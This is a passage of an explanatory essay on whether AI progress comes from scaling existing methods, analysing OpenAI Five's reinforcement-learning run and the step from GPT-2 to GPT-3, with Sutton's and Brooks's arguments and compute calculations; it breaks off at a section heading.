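# Scaling existing algorithms instead of inventing new ones: OpenAI Five, GPT-3 and what they imply for AI forecasts

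## What it means to scale a method without changing it

Scaling a method in artificial intelligence means running the same method with a bigger model, more training data or more computing power. Researchers have long disagreed about how far this can carry the field. Some expect most of the remaining progress to come from larger runs of known methods, while others think each big advance requires a new idea. Between 2018 and 2020, the company OpenAI obtained two results that bear on this dispute. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) attributes this mainly to scaling existing techniques "to unprecedented levels". GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann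 and colleagues, 2020) describes its training as similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, with a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

If those descriptions are accurate, a forecaster can predict much of AI progress by counting chips, which is much easier than guessing when someone will have a new idea. But "the same method" can mean several things, and the forecast depends on which meaning applies.

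### How a network learns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that represent words or the state of a game, multiplies and adds them using its own stored numbers, called parameters, and outputs other numbers. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are useful.

The adjusting goes in rounds. In the forward pass, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. In the backward pass it works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

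new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

That is one gradient step. Real training programs use a refinement such as Adam, which adapts the size of the move for each parameter. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in batches of up to 3.2 million, took somewhat more than 90,000 steps.

Language models get most of their training from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in ordinary text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the correct next token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

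In reinforcement learning, the network isn't given correct answers to learn from. It acts as a policy, which takes in what the player can observe and outputs a probability for each possible action. The system acts and receives a reward, for example for winning, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than expected more probable and the others less probable. The reward can come many actions later, since a game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions. The system also generates its own data by playing, so more computing power provides both more data and more learning from it, whereas in pretraining somebody has to find the text.

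### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, researchers often use petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (OpenAI, 2018) compares this unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time.

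For language models there is a shortcut which needs only two numbers, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since the program has to compute slopes both for the parameters and for the intermediate results: 4 more. So every parameter costs about 6 FLOP for every token, and

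C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. (D counts repeats. GPT-3 went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of its largest web collection.)

Brown and colleagues did this calculation for GPT-3. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19, the number of FLOP in a petaflop/s-day, gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine that sustains 10^15 operations a second. Berner and colleagues reported 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five, which is about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifth of GPT-3's total.

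The shortcut omits part of the attention operation, in which the model relates each token to the others in its window of text, but this hardly matters for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues' operation count implies that the ratio of the omitted part to the rest is the length of the window divided by twelve times the width of the network. For GPT-3 that is 2,048 / (12 × 12,288), or 1.4%. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* provides a different kind of check by estimating the compute behind AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, in two ways. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. An estimate based on two graphics chips running for five or six days, at a guessed third of their rated speed, gave 0.0058. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three across all its cases, which is about the precision to expect when a developer keeps the details private.

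The shortcut doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, where playing also uses compute. OpenAI Five used separate groups of machines to run the game, choose the moves and update the network. For either kind of training, the figure covers only the run that produced the model, not failed attempts or preliminary experiments.

### Five things that can change

OpenAI named three drivers of progress in AI: algorithmic innovation, data and compute. Defining an "unchanged" method requires more than three categories. "Algorithmic innovation" covers both the rule by which a network learns and the way its parts connect, and either can change without the other. The engineering of large runs should also be a separate category, because the extra compute is unusable without it.

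| What can change | What it covers | Strict reading of "unchanged" | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations spent on training | Grows | Grows |
| Data | Which text or games, and in what proportions | More from the same sources | Free to change |
| Learning algorithm | What the network optimises, and the rule for updating it | Same | Same principle, adjusted details |
| Architecture | How the network's parts connect | Same design, larger | Same family, with modifications |
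| Engineering | Splitting work among chips, saving memory, surviving crashes | Only what size demands | Free to change |

On the strict reading, only compute changes. No experiment can do exactly that, because by the formula above, compute rises only if the model or the number of tokens grows, and some settings have to be adjusted to match. The GPT-3 experiments come about as close as a real experiment can. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full GPT-3, and the largest used a learning rate ten times smaller than the smallest and batches about six times larger. Apart from such adjustments, they kept the same design and the same mixture of text, while compute rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

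The loose reading requires only that nobody introduced a new principle of learning, so the network still predicts the next token, or still learns from reward by the same family of algorithms. The data can be new, and the architecture can change, though some of these changes matter little anyway. GPT-3, for instance, computed attention more sparsely than GPT-2 did, but *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) found that this saves a negligible amount of compute in models of that size.

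The loose reading is too easy to satisfy, because people don't agree on what counts as a new principle, and a system can take a great deal of hard thinking without introducing one. For GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers had to split single matrix multiplications across several chips, write fast low-level code for those chips and reduce the memory each number took up. A participant in the discussion behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared models of this size to particle accelerator experiments, because they need so many people with different skills. None of this work is a new learning principle, but it would be odd to say that OpenAI only bought more chips.

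Whether a method counts as "existing" also depends on the starting date chosen for the comparison. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design from 2017, and was trained with Adam, from 2014. By OpenAI's estimates, the transformer paper used 0.089 petaflop/s-days and the Adam paper less than 0.0007. GPT-3 therefore took some 40,000 times as much compute as the work that introduced its architecture. This could be evidence for the importance of scale, because the idea was there early and the rest was size, or for the importance of ideas, because without that small experiment there would have been nothing to scale. Both readings seem partly right, so it helps to state which earlier work GPT-3 is being compared with.

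If the strict reading describes how progress happens, a forecaster can predict capability from projected compute alone. If only the loose reading does, the forecaster also has to argue that data, designs and engineering will keep improving.

### The general case for scale

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for relying on computation. It starts from the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay constant. If it did, the way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem, and this does work for a while. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. The hand-built knowledge then stops helping and starts to get in the way, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake it. Sutton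 thinks two kinds of method can use more computation more or less without limit: search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning.

His evidence is historical. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, adding learning from self-play to search. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with deep networks.

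These cases support a narrower claim than people often take from the essay. In each one, researchers succeeded with a different method that someone had to develop and that made better use of computation, rather than by running their existing method at greater size. So Sutton's lesson is advice about which methods to look for. It gives the loose reading some support and the strict one almost none. It also doesn't establish that today's language models are the right thing to scale. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, has described him as unconvinced by them. Patel paraphrased the objection, though he said he wasn't sure it was Sutton's own view, as being that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

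Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3 and now runs the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of the thesis that is more directly about scaling. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described a document he had written at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its claim was that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

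- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward
- two items to do with numerical stability, so that a very large computation runs smoothly

Amodei dates the document to 2017, but he also remembers that GPT-1, released in 2018, had just come out, so the date is a little uncertain. He thinks Sutton's essay makes basically the same argument.

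The list covers more than compute, despite what the name suggests. Two of its seven items concern data, and the stability items are largely matters of architecture and engineering. Amodei recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and that getting better at that text didn't carry over well to other text. By his account, broad generalisation began with GPT-2, when OpenAI switched to pages gathered from across the web. The strict reading treats that switch as a change of method, whereas Amodei includes it among the few things that matter.

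Amodei also believes that the hypothesis now holds for reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, and that performance on many kinds of task rises steadily with longer training. Patel pointed out that no scaling law for this was publicly known. In response, Amodei cited other companies' published results on mathematics contests and Anthropic's internal results, which outsiders can't check. His company's plans also depend on his being right.

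### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay was published, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. The networks that made deep learning famous for labelling images use convolution, a structure that people built in so that the network wouldn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture is still a cat on the right. People also choose the architecture and the training regime, and they assemble the data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore all of this and count only the knowledge that researchers no longer write in by hand.

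I think the record favours Brooks on this, and GPT-3, which appeared a year later, shows it well. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes. Its researchers trained a separate classifier to pick out documents resembling sources they already trusted, and removed near-duplicates. They then set by hand how often the model would see each source. The filtered web text made up about 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of what the model trained on, while Wikipedia got about five times its share of the available tokens. These are human judgements about what is worth reading, but they are much more general than written rules of grammar. The two essays are closer than their titles suggest, because Sutton could fairly reply that his complaint was about rules of that kind, and he himself mentions convolution as one of the few built-in notions that survived.

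Brooks's argument about cost has a more mixed record. He warned that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing, and that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments. Sutton's argument does depend on computation getting cheaper. But OpenAI had already found that the largest training runs were growing mainly because developers used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, so a slowdown in chips alone would not have stopped that growth. Brooks was right about who would be priced out, but his conclusion that the approach was unsustainable looks wrong so far. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest computing companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending.

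Brooks's remaining objection is still open. People can learn from a handful of examples, while networks need vast numbers, so he concluded that "something is missing". Amodei concedes that models train on trillions of tokens and that no human sees trillions of words. He calls this a genuine puzzle but guesses that it won't matter, partly because a trained model can learn quickly from material in its prompt, and partly because pretraining may stand in for some of the human brain's evolution as well as for a person's lifetime of learning. Others think the gap will matter. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, several prominent researchers have left the big AI companies to look for a different way of learning, though the article also found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

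## How OpenAI Five was built from a known algorithm

In Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. The game has professional players, and its 2019 world championship had a prize pool of more than $35 million. OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it looked too hard for existing reinforcement learning, and hoped that working on it would push the company to develop something better (OpenAI, 2019).

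Much of the difficulty comes from the length of a game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game. Berner and colleagues put a game of chess at 80 moves and Go at 150. When a team wins after 20,000 decisions, it is hard to tell which decisions helped. Players also see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to guess what is happening elsewhere. At each step, a hero had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 moves in chess and 250 in Go.

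Many researchers looked to hierarchical reinforcement learning as the remedy. In such a system, one policy sets a goal every so often, such as capturing a tower, and another chooses the individual moves, so the goal-setting policy has far fewer decisions to learn from. In June 2018, when its system had begun to beat amateurs, OpenAI wrote that researchers in the field, including its own, had generally believed long games would need a fundamental advance of this kind. Ten months later, it concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It added that most of its research effort had gone into reaching and using that scale.

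### The training loop

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, starting from random parameters. Its machines passed data round in a loop:

1. Ordinary processors ran the game, on 80,000 to 172,800 CPU cores at different times. They ran it at about half speed, because each machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many games at once.
2. For every decision, the game machines sent the state of play to a pool of 500 to 1,440 GPUs (graphics chips), which did the forward pass and drew an action from the probabilities that came out.
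3. After every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines sent a record of what had happened to a different pool of 480 to 1,536 GPUs, the optimisers.
4. Each optimiser picked random samples from the records it held and computed a gradient. The pool averaged the gradients, and all its members made the same update.
5. After 32 gradient steps the optimisers published the new parameters. The move-choosing GPUs fetched them, and the games already in progress carried on with a slightly better player.

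At the peak, each of 1,536 optimisers handled 120 samples of 16 timesteps, so a single gradient step drew on 2,949,120 timesteps of play.

The final version of the network had 159 million parameters, 84% of them in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from the 1990s that carries a memory forward from one step to the next. The network needed this memory because so much of the map is hidden at any moment. Five copies of the network, with identical parameters, controlled the five heroes of a team, and an extra input identified each copy's hero. Each copy received about 16,000 numbers giving positions, health, cooldown times and so on, rather than screen images, because drawing the picture for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

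The current policy played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%. The older opponents guarded against what OpenAI called strategy collapse, in which a policy learns a narrow set of tricks that beats its latest version and forgets how to play against other opponents. When the current policy beat an old version, that version became a less likely opponent, which left more games for versions that were still hard to beat.

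### The PPO update

The learning rule was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had published at OpenAI the year before the run began. It needs a measure of how good each action was. For that, the network has a second output, the value V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. After each step, the program compares the estimate with what followed:

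δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward just received, s_t is the state at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected. The advantage of an action, A_t, adds up these surprises over the following steps with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

This is generalised advantage estimation. OpenAI Five used λ = 0.95, so most of the weight fell on the next 20 decisions, which took less than three seconds of play. Anything later had to enter the calculation through V. If a good position at minute 20 tends to lead to a win at minute 40, V becomes high in that position, and the actions that led to it get credit immediately.

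PPO then adjusts the probability of each action according to its advantage, but only within a limit. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives an action, divided by the probability the old policy gave it when it played the game. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) means ρ held between those two bounds. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose some action 10% of the time and it turned out well. The objective rises as the new policy raises that figure to 12% and is flat beyond, so nothing pushes the probability any higher on the strength of this one sample. For an action that turned out badly, the push stops at 8%. The "min" keeps the limit from protecting mistakes: if an update has somehow raised a bad action to 15%, the full penalty still applies and pulls it back.

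The limit is needed because data from the old policy are a good guide only to similar policies. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using no limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

Those tests used networks with two layers of 64 units and trained for a million timesteps per task. At its peak, OpenAI Five used about three million timesteps in a single batch, with the same formula and the same ε. Researchers have since used the formula to train language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to improve on it.

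### Planning many minutes ahead

The number γ controls how far ahead the system looks. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon in game time,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.99926, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.00074, or about 180 seconds, and a reward that far off counts for about 37% of an immediate one. OpenAI Five's horizon began at 60 seconds and ended at 840, which is 14 minutes.

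OpenAI Five gave delayed rewards far more weight than was usual in earlier work. OpenAI compared the two using a reward's half-life, the delay at which it counts for half. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second, and by June 2018 OpenAI Five was using one of five minutes.

To test whether a longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished. This is the most direct evidence against the old belief about hierarchical methods, because an ordinary policy with no goal-setting layer learned from consequences thousands of decisions away. The longest horizons may not have mattered much to the final result, since a later agent surpassed OpenAI Five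 with a horizon of only six minutes.

### From losing to winning

The run that produced the champion began on 30 June 2018. Berner and colleagues list its results against strong human players:

| Date | Opponents | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
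| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five's single loss on 5 August came after the audience deliberately picked awkward heroes for it, according to OpenAI (2018). Its two defeats later in August at The International, the world championship, were closer, and it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. Six days before those defeats, OpenAI had dropped a rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier to deliver items, which had let the system attack without pause. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) listed more training, bug fixes and less hand-written logic as still needed, and did not attribute the defeats to the rule change.

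In April, OpenAI attributed the turnaround to one major change, an eightfold increase in training compute. It had already committed most of its machines to this run, so it got the increase by training for longer. Total experience grew from about 10,000 years of play to about 45,000. The April version won 99.9% of games against the August version, but OpenAI noted that the test used the current edition of the game, on which the August version had never trained.

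The two versions differed in more than the eightfold increase in compute. Berner and colleagues' list of changes shows that OpenAI doubled the width of the LSTM on 26 August, three days after the second defeat. This increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, which is still scaling. But over the following months the team also gave the system new information about the game and let it decide when to pay to bring a dead hero back, which a script had decided until then. So the comparison supports the view that compute was the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

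A few days after the match with OG, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five. OpenAI reports that the system won 99.4% of the games, or 7,215 of 7,257. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans quit before the end, in some cases right after seeing an unfavourable choice of heroes. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses). Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won, so the system was beatable, but in four days the public didn't find a trick that beat it reliably.

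### What 770 petaflop/s-days counts

Berner and colleagues' figure of 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days covers training up to the match with OG. They explain in an appendix that it counts only the arithmetic on the optimiser GPUs, which made up about 30% of the run's cost in dollars. The GPUs that chose the moves made up another 30%, the processors that ran the game 30%, and various overheads the rest. The whole run therefore cost more than three times as much as the optimiser GPUs. GPT-3's total includes all of its training arithmetic, so comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the gap between the systems.

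The figure also omits everything OpenAI spent before it last restarted training from scratch, and Berner and colleagues warn readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

### Bigger batches and fresher data

Repeating the full run with variations was impractical, so the team tested its main choices on smaller runs of about a week. It measured skill with a rating system called TrueSkill. Random play scored 0, a simple hand-written bot scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

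One test concerned the batch size, the amount of play used for each gradient step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so training needs fewer steps, but it requires more machines of every kind. Ideally, doubling the machines would halve the time needed to reach the same skill. With a batch eight times larger, training reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster. Since that took eight times the machines, it used roughly 3.2 times as much compute. Larger batches could become more efficient later in training, because the speedup was greater at 175 than at lower ratings, and 175 is still far from championship level. The team also hadn't tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, which may have reduced the benefit of larger batches.

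The tests of data quality gave stronger results. Early in the project, the game machines played whole games before sending any data to the optimisers. By then the data were hours old and the policy had changed over thousands of gradient steps, so the gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final design, the machines sent data after about every 30 seconds of play. Learning slowed markedly when the researchers delayed the data by about eight parameter versions, which was only a few minutes in a run of many months.

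Reusing data was just as harmful. If the optimisers used each sample two or three times, training could take twice as long, and in the run with an eighth of the usual game machines, the agent never got past a rating of 75, below the hand-written bot. This is an odd result for PPO, because Schulman and colleagues had presented its ability to safely make several passes over the same data as its main attraction. At OpenAI Five's scale, those extra passes slowed learning, so the team aimed to use each sample about once.

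Berner and colleagues conclude that, early in training, good data matter even more than the amount of compute. OpenAI got good data through engineering, by making the training loop faster and running enough machines to play the games. Without this, the extra compute would have achieved little. A lab with the same algorithm and number of chips but a slower loop might have concluded that PPO couldn't learn Dota 2 at all.

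### Rerun

After beating OG, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun. It used the final version of the game, the full-sized network and the settings the team had arrived at over ten months of work. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 20% of what OpenAI Five had used, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

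So the same learning algorithm reached a higher level with a fifth of the compute, which means that a finished environment and good settings reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of five. The experiment doesn't separate the several possible reasons. OpenAI Five had spent its first two months with a much smaller network and many months on versions of the game that no longer mattered. The team had also changed its settings many times by trial and error. In the last days before The International, the team repeatedly adjusted the learning rate in the hope of a late gain, and afterwards concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such numbers. During Rerun it changed only four settings. The original run had also levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, so the repeated changes may have done some lasting harm.

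Nobody could have trained Rerun first, because the team learned from the long run what the final environment and settings should be. The 80% of compute that Rerun did without was therefore not wasted. But the gap matters for forecasts based on compute, because the amount needed to reach a result for the first time and the amount needed to repeat it are poor guides to each other.

### How far "no new algorithm" holds

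The claim is accurate about the learning rule. PPO, generalised advantage estimation, the LSTM and the Adam optimiser had all been published before the run began. The team also tried Q-learning, evolutionary methods and other policy gradient algorithms early in the project, and settled on PPO because it was the first to show progress. But OpenAI added a good deal to that rule that a purely general method wouldn't have.

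A system that learned only from winning and losing would get one signal per 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI also rewarded things that players agree are good. A win was worth 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero lost 1 point for dying. Rewards other than the win shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because the large rewards late in the game would otherwise have outweighed those from the opening. A setting called team spirit controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards. It started low, so that each hero could first learn to fight, and rose until all five received the team's average. OpenAI team members drew up the list of rewards once, from their own knowledge of the game, and barely changed it afterwards.

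The researchers also tested training on wins and losses alone in a small run. The agent reached a rating of 155, enough to beat the hand-written bot consistently, but it needed many more games than the same system with the detailed reward. Human knowledge about Dota 2 therefore partly substituted for compute. No one has tested whether compute could replace that knowledge entirely, up to championship level.

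Scripts with fixed rules also chose which items a hero bought, which abilities it improved, which items it kept at hand and where the courier went. Berner and colleagues think the agent would have played better if it had controlled these choices, but say they left the scripts in because it had already reached superhuman level. To pick heroes before a match, they computed the network's estimate of its chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams, then used classic game-tree search to find the pick that left the opponents the weakest reply.

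The restriction on heroes is the most serious qualification. The full game had 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play only 17, and its human opponents were limited to the same 17. Small tests suggested that adding heroes would mainly take more compute, since early training with 80 was only about 20% slower. But when the team tried to train with 25, play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks and wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for the match. OpenAI hadn't investigated why, though its guesses included too small a network and too little training time. Irpan (2019), commenting from outside the project, pointed out that strategies learned with a limited pool may not carry over to the full game. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a large part of Dota 2, but it is unknown how much more compute it would have needed for the full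 game.

### Surgery

One technique, which OpenAI called surgery, came close to being an algorithmic contribution. The network often needed new inputs or a new size because the makers of Dota 2 regularly changed the game's rules and OpenAI kept changing its own code. The usual response is to restart training, but with around twenty major changes and two months for a full training run, that would have taken 40 months. OpenAI instead altered the trained network and continued training it.

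The aim is that the network behaves exactly as before right after the change. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W a table of parameters, and the team wants to add some inputs x′. It extends the table with zeros:

[W 0] applied to (x, x′) = Wx + 0·x′ = Wx

Weights on new inputs started at zero, so the network's output stayed the same, and later gradient steps changed those weights if the inputs proved useful. Doubling the LSTM was harder because its memory feeds back into itself, and new units that started at zero would all have stayed identical. The team therefore used random values small enough not to hurt play. It introduced new actions by gradually raising the share of training games that included them from zero to 100%. When it skipped this step for the decision to revive a hero, the network first made bad revivals and then began to adapt its whole strategy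 to games full of them.

Surgery built on Net2Net, an earlier method for enlarging networks, and didn't alter how the system learned from a game. It made a ten-month run possible, during which OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG. One drawback was that the tools couldn't remove inputs, so the network kept several inputs it no longer used. The order of the changes also had unplanned effects. One powerful item, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, caused no trouble in the original run but made Rerun worse until the team banned it. The team's guess is that the original run avoided the problem because OpenAI Five met the item only after its heroes had learned to share all their rewards.

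Of the five categories in the previous section, only the learning algorithm stayed the same. The data came from a game whose rules and reward the team kept adjusting, the architecture grew, and the engineering was new. The method was therefore unchanged in the loose sense but not in the strict one.

### AlphaStar and the robot hand

While OpenAI worked on Dota 2, DeepMind was training AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, another long game with hidden information. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players, using considerably more new methods than OpenAI Five. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of players. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of twelve agents.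 Some agents trained to beat all the others, while agents called exploiters trained only to find weaknesses that the main agents could then fix. DeepMind also introduced a new update rule, which learns from stretches of play that went better than expected.

The human games were essential. In a simplified test, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while the version without human data reached 149, lower than the easiest opponent built into the game. According to Vinyals and colleagues, good strategies in StarCraft take thousands of correct steps in a row, and a half-learned strategy is worse than not trying it, so random exploration almost never finds a good one.

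This makes it hard to treat OpenAI Five as proof that self-play and compute are enough for any game of this kind. Vinyals and colleagues observe that OpenAI had simplified the rules, limited the heroes, scripted some decisions and rewarded intermediate steps by hand, whereas AlphaStar played the full game, saw the map through a camera as people do, and was rewarded mainly for winning. The scripted item purchases handled the kind of long-range planning that AlphaStar learned from human replays. Both teams seem to have needed human knowledge about what to try, though they supplied it in different ways. The comparison is imperfect because the games differ, DeepMind never ran PPO on StarCraft at OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI never tested its system without the scripts.

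OpenAI's next project is better evidence that the method was general. In October 2019 it presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, a task very different from Dota 2. The hand was trained with the same reinforcement learning code as OpenAI Five, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). But here too the code wasn't enough by itself. The hand learned in simulation, and a simulated hand never behaves exactly like a real one. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, credit the result partly to automatic domain randomisation, which they call a novel algorithm. It generates increasingly varied and difficult simulated worlds as the policy improves.

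Both projects depended on a simulator. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play to reach its skill level, and OpenAI acknowledged that collecting that much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

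## What changed and what did not from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Language models learn from text that people have already written, so they don't need a simulator like the one used to train OpenAI Five. GPT-3 also had a direct predecessor from the same company, GPT-2, which makes it easier to check how much of the method stayed the same.

That predecessor was GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They reasoned that web text already contains examples of people carrying out tasks. An article might quote a politician in French, for example, and then translate the remark. A model that predicts such pages well enough should learn something about translation, even though nobody trains it to translate. This worked to a degree, but GPT-2 remained far behind specialised systems on most practical tasks.

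| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers and width | 48 layers, 1,600 units wide | 96 layers, 12,288 units wide |
| Training text | 40 GB from pages linked on Reddit | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus a larger set of Reddit-linked pages, two book collections and Wikipedia |
| Tokens seen | Not published | 300 billion |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
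| Attention | Dense in every layer | Alternating dense and sparse layers |
| Batch size | About 0.5 million tokens | 3.2 million tokens |
| Training compute | Tens of petaflop/s-days (OpenAI's later estimate) | About 3,640 petaflop/s-days |

The compute estimate for GPT-2 comes from Brown and colleagues, who mention it in passing when discussing energy use. If "tens" of petaflop/s-days means anything from 20 to 90, GPT-3 took between 40 and 180 times as much compute. The estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, even 20 petaflop/s-days would mean that GPT-2 processed about 190 billion tokens. Its training text had fewer than 19 billion tokens, the size of the expanded version OpenAI later made for GPT-3, so GPT-2 would have been trained on the whole text at least ten times. That is possible, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms it.

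GPT-3 kept much of GPT-2's method. It still learned by predicting the next token, and it used the same way of splitting text into tokens, the same scheme for setting the initial parameters and the same placement of the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

Strictly speaking, two rows of the table show a change of method. One is attention. GPT-3 alternates dense layers, which relate each token to every earlier token in the window, with sparse layers, which relate each token only to others within a local band. As the first section noted, this saves almost no compute in a model of GPT-3's size, so it is little more than a nominal change.

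The change in data is more serious. For GPT-2, OpenAI used web pages from Reddit links that had received at least three "karma", the site's approval points. Radford and colleagues had considered Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but found too much of it unintelligible. For GPT-3, OpenAI used the filtered Common Crawl text described in the first section, and the Reddit-linked pages fell to 22% of the training text. GPT-3's training text also included Wikipedia, which OpenAI had removed from GPT-2's along with non-English pages, and about 7% of its words were not in English.

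### Putting the task in the prompt

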